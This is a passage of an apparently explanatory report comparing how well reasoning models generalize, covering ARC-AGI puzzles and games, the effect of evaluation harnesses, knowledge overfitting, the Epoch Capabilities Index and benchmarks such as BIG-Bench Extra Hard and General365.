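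The method is the same for any number of known terms, but more terms mean more work. With 255 known terms, about half of them switched on in each example, the model has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms. The table shows how many answers two leading models from earlier in 2026 got right, both at high reasoning effort.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
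|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code were server errors. Qwen models with up to 30 billion parameters showed the same pattern at smaller sizes, with accuracy falling to near chance by 31 known terms. Code also made a large difference for these models.

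Koplow and colleagues tested whether running the code mattered or only the planning that went into it. They let two Qwen models solve one step with a program, then switched off code execution for the next. The models could still see their working program and revise their answers three times, but they scored below 1%, so running the code was essential.

A model that writes a correct program for this task has worked out the general method, because the same program works for any number of terms. Its failure without tools shows that it cannot carry out the method thousands of times without running code. Someone who compared two models without tools might therefore mistake a difference in how many steps they can execute reliably for a difference in generalization. The agents that wrote Python programs to generate code in obscure languages also used a tool to get around a weakness, and in both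 cases the harness determined whether that workaround was available.

### From small models to the largest ones

The training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while R1 has 671 billion, and this difference in size may matter a great deal. For example, several smaller models lost accuracy on GSM1k's new grade-school math problems, while the leading models lost almost none.

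The variety of training problems may matter even more. OMEGA's model was trained on 1,000 problems of one or two types, whereas a large company trains its models on many subjects at once, and some of the problems will require several skills together. According to He and colleagues' results, that kind of training carries over best. R1's reasoning training concentrated on mathematics and code, yet R1 also improved a lot on radio word puzzles, which one would not have predicted from OMEGA's results on new strategies alone.

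OMEGA's near-zero scores on new strategies are the least safe to extend to the models of 2026. Koplow and colleagues point to reported solutions of open problems, such as the one OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as a sign that reasoning models can go somewhat beyond their training. A model that could only repeat practised methods would be unlikely to solve such a problem. But one success does not show how reliably a model can do this, and the circuit results show that strong models still fail at long calculations without tools.

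These experiments support one premise of Toloka's argument about o1 and R1, that training on a narrow range of problems raises scores on similar problems more than on distant ones. They cannot show that DeepSeek trained on a narrower range than OpenAI, or that this caused the gaps. A developer could test the idea on a large model by leaving one family of problems out of its training and then testing the model on that family. None of these studies includes such a test.

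## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games with unstated rules

Outsiders can write problems of a kind that a commercial model's training probably did not include, though they cannot remove a family of problems from that training. The AI researcher François Chollet did this in 2019 with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models and runs a yearly competition. The foundation released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

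### Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human player and still be useless at a new board game.

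Efficiency is hard to compare unless everyone starts with similar knowledge and gets the same practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains how the puzzles are designed to meet these conditions. The puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple facts about shapes and arithmetic with small numbers, which children usually acquire before the age of four. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing one puzzle's rule does not solve another. The solver typically sees only three examples of the rule.

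An example consists of two grids of coloured cells, an input and an output. The solver has to work out what turns one into the other and then draw the output for a new input, with two attempts. Here is an invented puzzle, simpler than most:

| | Coloured shapes in the input | What remains in the output | Rules that this excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue bar of three cells at the top, red cell at the bottom | Blue bar | Keep the red shape; keep the lowest shape |
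| Example 2 | Blue pair at the top, red square of four cells at the bottom | Red square | Keep the blue shape; keep the highest shape |
| Example 3 | Green bar of five cells, blue pair, yellow cell | Green bar | Remove only the smallest shape |
| Test | Orange bar of six cells, grey square of four cells, red cell | ? | |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the highest shape or the largest one. The second example rules out colour and height, but keeping the largest shape and removing the smallest still give the same results when there are only two shapes. The third example shows which rule is right, and the answer to the test is a grid with only the orange bar. Orange does not appear in any example, so a solver that had learned something about particular colours could not use it here.

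People see the shapes in a grid at a glance, but a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and has to find the shapes first. A low score may therefore partly reflect the format.

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and withholds others. ARC-AGI-2 has a private set of 120 puzzles for the competition and a semi-private set of another 120 for commercial models. Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers. ARC Prize prohibits the companies from keeping the data but acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time.

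Two people who took the private part of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Ordinary people can therefore solve every puzzle, though any one of them might score below 100%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

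### How o1's lead over R1 depended on reasoning effort

In Toloka's comparison, o1 scored 32.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and R1 scored 15.8%. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports the same score for R1 but gives three different scores for o1.

| Model | Puzzles solved (%) | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14 | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8 | 6,000 | $0.06 |
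| o1, low effort | 20.5 | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31 | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35 | 22,000 | $1.31 |

Toloka's 32.0% may be an earlier result. *OpenAI's o3*, a December 2024 article in the Interconnects newsletter, lists 32% for what appears to be o1 at high effort.

o1's lead over R1 was therefore anywhere from 5 to 19 points, depending on how long o1 thought. At low effort, the two models wrote about the same amount, and o1 led by 4.7 points. The semi-private set had 100 puzzles, which gives that lead a standard error of about 5.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The leads at medium and high effort are 2.6 and 3.2 standard errors. ARC Prize compared R1 with o1 at low effort and called it "competitive with OpenAI's o1 system", almost the opposite of Toloka's conclusion. ARC Prize had already argued, when OpenAI introduced the o1 models, that scores alone no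 longer suffice to compare systems that can think for different lengths of time.

But longer reasoning does not explain the whole gap. R1-Zero generated almost as much text per puzzle as o1 did at medium effort but solved fewer than half as many puzzles.

It is also unclear whether R1 trailed because its training was narrow. ARC Prize considers these puzzles similar to the mathematics and code on which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. R1 started from the same base model as R1-Zero, but its training was more varied, including general writing and code engineering. R1 did far better than R1-Zero on Aider Polyglot, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores differ by less than 2 points. If narrow training had held R1 back, one would expect the added variety to have helped more on ARC-AGI-1.

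ARC-AGI-2 could not settle the question because it was too hard for both companies' models. When the benchmark launched, the AI news site Data Phoenix reported that R1 had scored 0.3% and that o1-pro was estimated to score 1%.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 24% to 91% in a year

Entries to the yearly competition must run offline on limited hardware, so competitors cannot call a leading commercial model. The 2025 winners solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model. They generated large numbers of practice puzzles and used test-time training, in which the model trains briefly on the examples of each new puzzle before answering it.

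The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% required for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the winning score comes from the hidden puzzles.

An increase of 67 points on 120 puzzles is too large to be due to chance, but the competitors also had much better models to build on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. The entry used an open-weight model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four small graphics processors. Several copies of the model worked separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs to transform the grids. Another agent then inspected their solutions and revised the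 answers. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

Software around a model had also made a large difference a year earlier. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq built a harness that had the model repeatedly check and improve its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per puzzle.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4% of the semi-private puzzles without such a harness, and 97.5% of those in ARC-AGI-1. Both sets are now close to saturation.

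### Knowledge overfitting

Some of this progress may come from training on ARC material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and referred to magenta as 6, matching the colour codes used in ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material, and they call this problem knowledge overfitting.

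A private test set keeps a model from memorizing the answers, but it does not prevent the model from practicing on the whole range of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this. A model generates puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, most of the private ones would be similar to something the model had practiced.

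The invented puzzle above, in which one shape stays and the others disappear, shows how this would help. Someone new to puzzles of this kind has to think of size as a possible criterion. A model that has practised on hundreds of them, with rules about size, colour, position and symmetry, only has to check which familiar rule fits. It then solves a puzzle it has never seen, but with less adaptation than the test's makers intended.

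The colour codes are only weak evidence that this happened on a large scale. The public puzzles had been on the web for years, so a model could have learned the codes without deliberate preparation. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help much in finding a rule. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with ARC raised scores, but they could not measure the effect or tell whether developers had prepared their models intentionally.

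OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case of preparation, because OpenAI acknowledged it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) states that OpenAI trained an early version of o3 on the public training puzzles, which is a legitimate use of them. That version scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training contributed to the scores.

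Very small networks give a rough idea of how well a model can do when trained only on puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters and no general pretraining, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. This is higher than o1's score at high effort, although the two models may have been tested on different sets of puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2. One entry to the 2026 competition, a network with 76 million parameters and likewise no pretraining, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

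These networks have no general knowledge of the world and cannot hold a conversation. Few people would say they generalize more broadly than o1, so a higher score on ARC-AGI-1 is limited evidence of broad generalization for large models too. It shows that a system is better at finding new rules within one kind of puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games instead of the older puzzles, so practice on those puzzles should help less. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to find out how they behave by experimenting.

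Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". To make sure luck was not enough, they also required that a million moves of random play not beat any level after the first.

To keep the games distinct, the designers compared the programs needed to solve them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

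The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. For example, a model that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 earns (10/20)² = 25% of the credit for that level.

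Suppose that a game has six levels and that each level's weight equals its number, for a total weight of 21. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people do earns

(1 + 2 + 3) / 21 = 29%

If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it earns a quarter of that score, or 7%. A score of 7% can therefore mean that a model finished half the levels of every game.

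An average person would score below 100%, because the baseline leaves out players who got stuck on a level, and about half of those who finished it were slower than the median. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can reason for as long as its budget allows without losing credit, so the score measures how efficiently the model uses experience, not computation or money.

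### Nine months of scores

The scores below were measured on the semi-private games using ARC Prize's standard harness. The best score at launch comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

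| Time | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

In the 2026 competition, the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, using software that runs offline. Nobody claimed the track's $700,000 grand prize.

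Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. The ARC-AGI-3 games require more exploration, memory and long sequences of actions than the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and are scored more strictly, so the gap does not show how much the model's puzzle score depended on practice that did not carry over. The standard harness may also have made the games harder to learn.

### OpenAI's two settings

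GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games, so its score of only 7.8% surprised OpenAI. The company examined some of the model's games and concluded that the harness caused much of the poor performance.

OpenAI's models reason privately before each action. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model saw its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including early observations about how the game worked.

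OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI argues that the higher score better represents the model people use, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, use the same two settings.

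OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since its score had just fallen well behind Anthropic's. The experiment is still informative, because the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI did not report a separate score for each setting, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI used the public games, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. The difference is hard to adjust for because ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private games with the official harness.

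Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He told critics that a harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" is still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

Zeng and colleagues show what a more specialized harness can do. Their system, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan the next moves. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol has three very different scores:

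| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's harness, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| Schema | 95.4 |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers took every game with a score below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The games were also public, so the developers could see what kinds of games their harness had to handle. A harness can overfit, as a model can. Noqta, a technology company, reports on its blog that ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness built for particular public games, and the model scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

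### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports two scores for commercial models, one from a standard harness and one from a "provider adapter". The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own method for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at every level of reasoning effort.

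| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) | Gain from the adapter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

With 55 games, each score in the standard column has a standard error of at most 7 points, so chance cannot explain the adapter's gains. Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard runs.

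In the bottom row, where reasoning is set to "none", the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, even though there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. This suggests that retained reasoning explains only part of the improvement, and that compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation also helped.

Another odd result is that, with the standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. This may be because a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking into visible notes, which the standard harness keeps, but ARC Prize did not test this.

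EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. ARC Prize continues to use the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions and supplies all the information needed to solve the games. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve them with that information.

OpenAI's products normally retain the model's reasoning, so the adapter score is the better guide to how well the model can learn a new game in those products. The standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes, because it keeps nothing else from earlier in the game. A model trained with retained reasoning has had little need to develop that skill. A model that depends on its usual harness is less robust in one respect, though it may learn new rules just as well.

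The choice also affects the ranking. Faisal reports these scores for December:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but with adapters it could at best tie with GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference between Astra and Gemini shrinks from about 20 points to 2.5 with adapters. Someone who saw only the standard scores might conclude that Gemini is much worse than Astra at learning unfamiliar games, but most of the difference disappears with Google's own settings.

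Even with the standard harness, Fable's 11-point lead over Astra could be due to chance. On 55 games, that lead is about 1.3 standard errors if each game counts as either won or lost. The true standard error is probably smaller, because games can earn partial credit and both models played the same games. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so its results don't show how much a score would vary between runs.

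### Practice or adaptation

GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence that it can work out new rules. It had not seen the semi-private games unless they had leaked, and it could not have learned each game's rules from general practice. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

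The model's notes also show it learning during play. It recorded the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote small programs for each game. In the game with guards and patrols, it started with a program to navigate the maze, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols' movements.

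The model was much less cost-efficient than people, however. Its best run cost about $19,000, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs, so the model's higher cost does not count against it there, but a claim of human-level efficiency depends on which resource is measured.

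Developers could still have prepared for ARC-AGI-3. They had six months between its launch and the release of GPT-6 Astra, and they could study its 25 public games and generate many more like them. OpenAI has not published a list of the games it trained the model on. The rise in scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in that time could come from better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both.

Competition entries are easier to inspect. Frieder's system reached 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs, so whatever the system knew about each game's own rules, it learned while playing. Frieder entered both the puzzle and game tracks, with two selected submissions in each. One of the two in each track used a model further trained by reinforcement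 learning, so it may have benefited from general practice.

Practice may also help a model adapt. A model that has practised on thousands of games may have learned a general method for exploring a new one, just as a person who has played many board games picks up the next one faster. That would be a real improvement in learning games, but testing on more games of the same kind cannot show whether it extends to learning a new job or a new branch of science. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but notes that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

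In response, the foundation plans to change the format again with ARC-AGI-4, which it intends to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The tasks will require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. The first scores should be the hardest to attribute to practice, since developers will have had the least time to prepare. They will still need to be interpreted carefully, because GPT-5.6 Sol's first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also low, and changing two settings tripled its result on the public games.

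## Whether unusual tests measure more than general ability

The models that do best on ARC-AGI usually also do best on tests of mathematics, science and programming. A model that trails on an unusual test may therefore simply be weaker overall, in a way that common tests are too easy to show. If so, R1's low scores on word puzzles and chess would not be special evidence about generalization, because a hard enough mathematics test would have shown the same weakness.

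### How a single ability can produce both a tie and a gap

Item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams, makes the objection precise. Suppose a model has ability C and a benchmark has difficulty D. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a controls how steeply the score rises with ability. The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. In the invented example below, model A has an ability of 144, model B has an ability of 140, and a is 0.2.

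| Benchmark (invented figures) | Difficulty | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 125 | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| Hard | 142 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Very hard | 160 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The difference in ability is four points in every row. The models score almost the same on the easy benchmark because both are near the maximum, and on the very hard one because both are near zero. In this example B is slightly worse at everything, but someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that B had practised for the easy benchmark and generalizes poorly.

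### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach to calculate its Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for a model's general ability. Its researchers describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

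In the September 2026 data, o1 scores 142.7 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. The gap equals about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. The 90% intervals, 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 137.3 to 140.8 for R1, do not quite overlap, so o1 was probably the stronger model overall, which is a premise of the objection. But the index uses data from Aider Polyglot and LiveBench, which account for some of o1's leads in Toloka's table, so it is not fully independent of the tests in dispute.

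Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captures about half the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Some unusual tests have almost as much weight as standard ones. GPQA Diamond has a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.27 for SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, and 0.26 for WeirdML, which consists of novel machine-learning tasks. This supports the objection, because a test that measured something separate should have a weight near zero.

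The second component is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at using a computer to complete tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized the pattern as "Claude", and the five models that score highest on this component are all Anthropic's. The remaining components are no larger than random data would produce.

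The analysis may overstate the general factor. Most models have not taken most tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models, which tends to make scores look more consistent than they are. Earlier studies also found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one that found a single general factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks and 39 models.

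Those models date from 2019 to 2025, and a long time span inflates such correlations. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size predicts reading ability well because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds it predicts very little. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. o1 and R1 came out within weeks of each other, so these correlations are a poor guide to how closely their scores should agree.

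A general factor can also exist without a general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence.

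The distinction matters for Toloka's argument because, in the contingent world, R1's position on the index would mostly reflect how many subjects DeepSeek had covered in training. A low score on an unusual test would suggest that DeepSeek had missed that subject.

### Predicting a score and examining what is left over

Image recognition provided early evidence that unusual tests may measure little beyond general ability. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models largely stayed the same. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that a model's accuracy on familiar images often very closely predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, though the relationship was weak for some kinds of change.

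This history only partly applies to language models. The models that Recht and colleagues compared had mostly learned from the same photographs, so one was unlikely to lead because its developer had trained it on more subjects. OpenAI and DeepSeek chose their own training data, so one of their models could lead for that reason.

The image research also suggests a way to test the objection, which is to compare a model's score on the unusual test with the score its general ability predicts. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to other models' results. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. Ideally, the general index leaves out the unusual test, since otherwise the prediction is partly circular. The result fits the objection if the actual score is close to the predicted one, but not if it is far below.

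The radio word puzzles that Wu and colleagues collected allow a rough version of this test. A line fitted to the scores of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.5, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises by 4.1 percentage points for each point of ECI.

| Model | ECI | Predicted score (%) | Actual score (%) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 11.1 | 11 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 29.9 | 30 | +0.1 |
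| o3-mini, high effort | 141.5 | 45.9 | 48 | +2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 141.8 | 47.1 | 45 | −2.1 |
| R1 (not used for the line) | 139.7 | 38.5 | 36 | −2.5 |
| o1 (not used for the line) | 142.7 | 50.8 | 61 | +10.2 |

General ability accounts for about 12 points of the 25-point gap between o1 and R1. Most of the rest comes from o1 scoring higher than predicted, since R1 came close to its predicted score. Toloka could still argue that o1 generalizes unusually well, but the result does not support the idea that R1 has an exceptional weakness that was masked by its high scores on common tests.

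The line is fitted to only four models, and o1's index is uncertain enough to move its predicted score by several points. Its remainder is only about two standard errors. The example therefore illustrates the method but is weak evidence about how the models compare.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard and the harmonic mean

Results from a broad collection of odd tasks should be harder to dismiss than results from one kind of puzzle. Google DeepMind made BIG-Bench Extra Hard by replacing each of the 23 tasks in an older, nearly saturated benchmark with a much harder one. In one task, the model must track objects whose colour, size, smell and other properties keep changing. The Decoder's *OpenAI beats Deepseek by a surprisingly wide margin* reports scores of 44.8% for o3-mini at high effort and 6.8% for R1. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, outscored R1, at 9.8%.

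General ability can't easily explain this result. o3-mini is less than two points above R1 on the index, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is about four points below it. The way of averaging explains a good deal, however. These scores are harmonic means, which depend heavily on a model's worst tasks. For n task scores, the harmonic mean is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Suppose one model scores 50% on each of five tasks, while another scores 60% on four of them and 1% on the fifth.

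| Model (invented figures) | Task scores (%) | Plain average (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Uneven | 60, 60, 60, 60, 1 | 48.2 | 4.7 |

The uneven model does better on four of the five tasks, but its harmonic mean is less than a tenth of the other's. The harmonic mean is undefined when any score is zero, so it then needs a small adjustment. R1 resembles the uneven model because it completely failed the task about changing objects. A plain average gives R1 a much higher score and narrows its gap to o3-mini.

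The harmonic mean is a reasonable choice for a test of general reasoning because it rewards models that have no serious weakness. But R1 answered more of the questions correctly than its score of 6.8% suggests. The benchmark's makers mainly attribute R1's failures to losing track when it could not reach a solution within the length of text it can handle well. This limits R1 on long problems, but it is different from being unable to work out an unfamiliar one.

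### General365

In *GENERAL365*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) criticize BIG-Bench Extra Hard for using templates. They had Gemini 3 Pro rate how closely the reasoning matched in pairs of similar problems, on a scale from 0 to 5. BIG-Bench Extra Hard averaged 4.80, and 83.5% of its rated pairs received a 5. Failing one of its tasks is therefore a bit like failing the same problem many times.

Their own benchmark averaged 2.16. After discarding any problems that top models solved easily, they had 365 original problems that need only school knowledge. They added three variants of each, for a total of 1,460. The variants change the surface story or some of the conditions but need the same reasoning skills. In one problem, five strangers stand in order of age, and 15 clues describe their ages, clothes, shoes and home regions. The question asks for the product of every age that C might have. C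 can only be 12 or 35, so the answer is 420, and several of the clues about shoes and clothes don't matter.

Of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 62.8%. Scores were about 10 points below average on problems with misleading information or rules that defy common sense, and on problems that require finding the best strategy. The main results combine the original problems and their variants, so they do not show how often a model solved an original but failed its variants. The benchmark therefore tests breadth more directly than robustness. The newest models in the table date from February 2026, so 62.8% is an old record.

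Liu and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning is "heavily domain-dependent" because models score low on their test but near-perfectly in mathematics. The scores alone don't show this. Liu and colleagues had removed the easy problems from their test, and a test of only hard mathematics problems would also produce low scores.

The method of prediction and remainder is more informative here because 17 reasoning models have both a General365 score and an ECI value. In a straight-line fit to all 17, the General365 score rises by 1.4 percentage points for each point of ECI, and ECI explains about 60% of the variation in scores. The table shows ten of the models.

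| Model | ECI | Predicted score (%) | Actual score (%) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 62.9 | 62.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 56.2 | 56.4 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 54.4 | 48.6 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 53.7 | 54.9 | +1.2 |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 53.6 | 51.0 | −2.6 |
| GLM-5 | 146.2 | 53.3 | 59.9 | +6.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 143.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 | +7.2 |
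| o3-mini | 141.5 | 46.8 | 44.4 | −2.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 141.3 | 46.5 | 52.9 | +6.4 |

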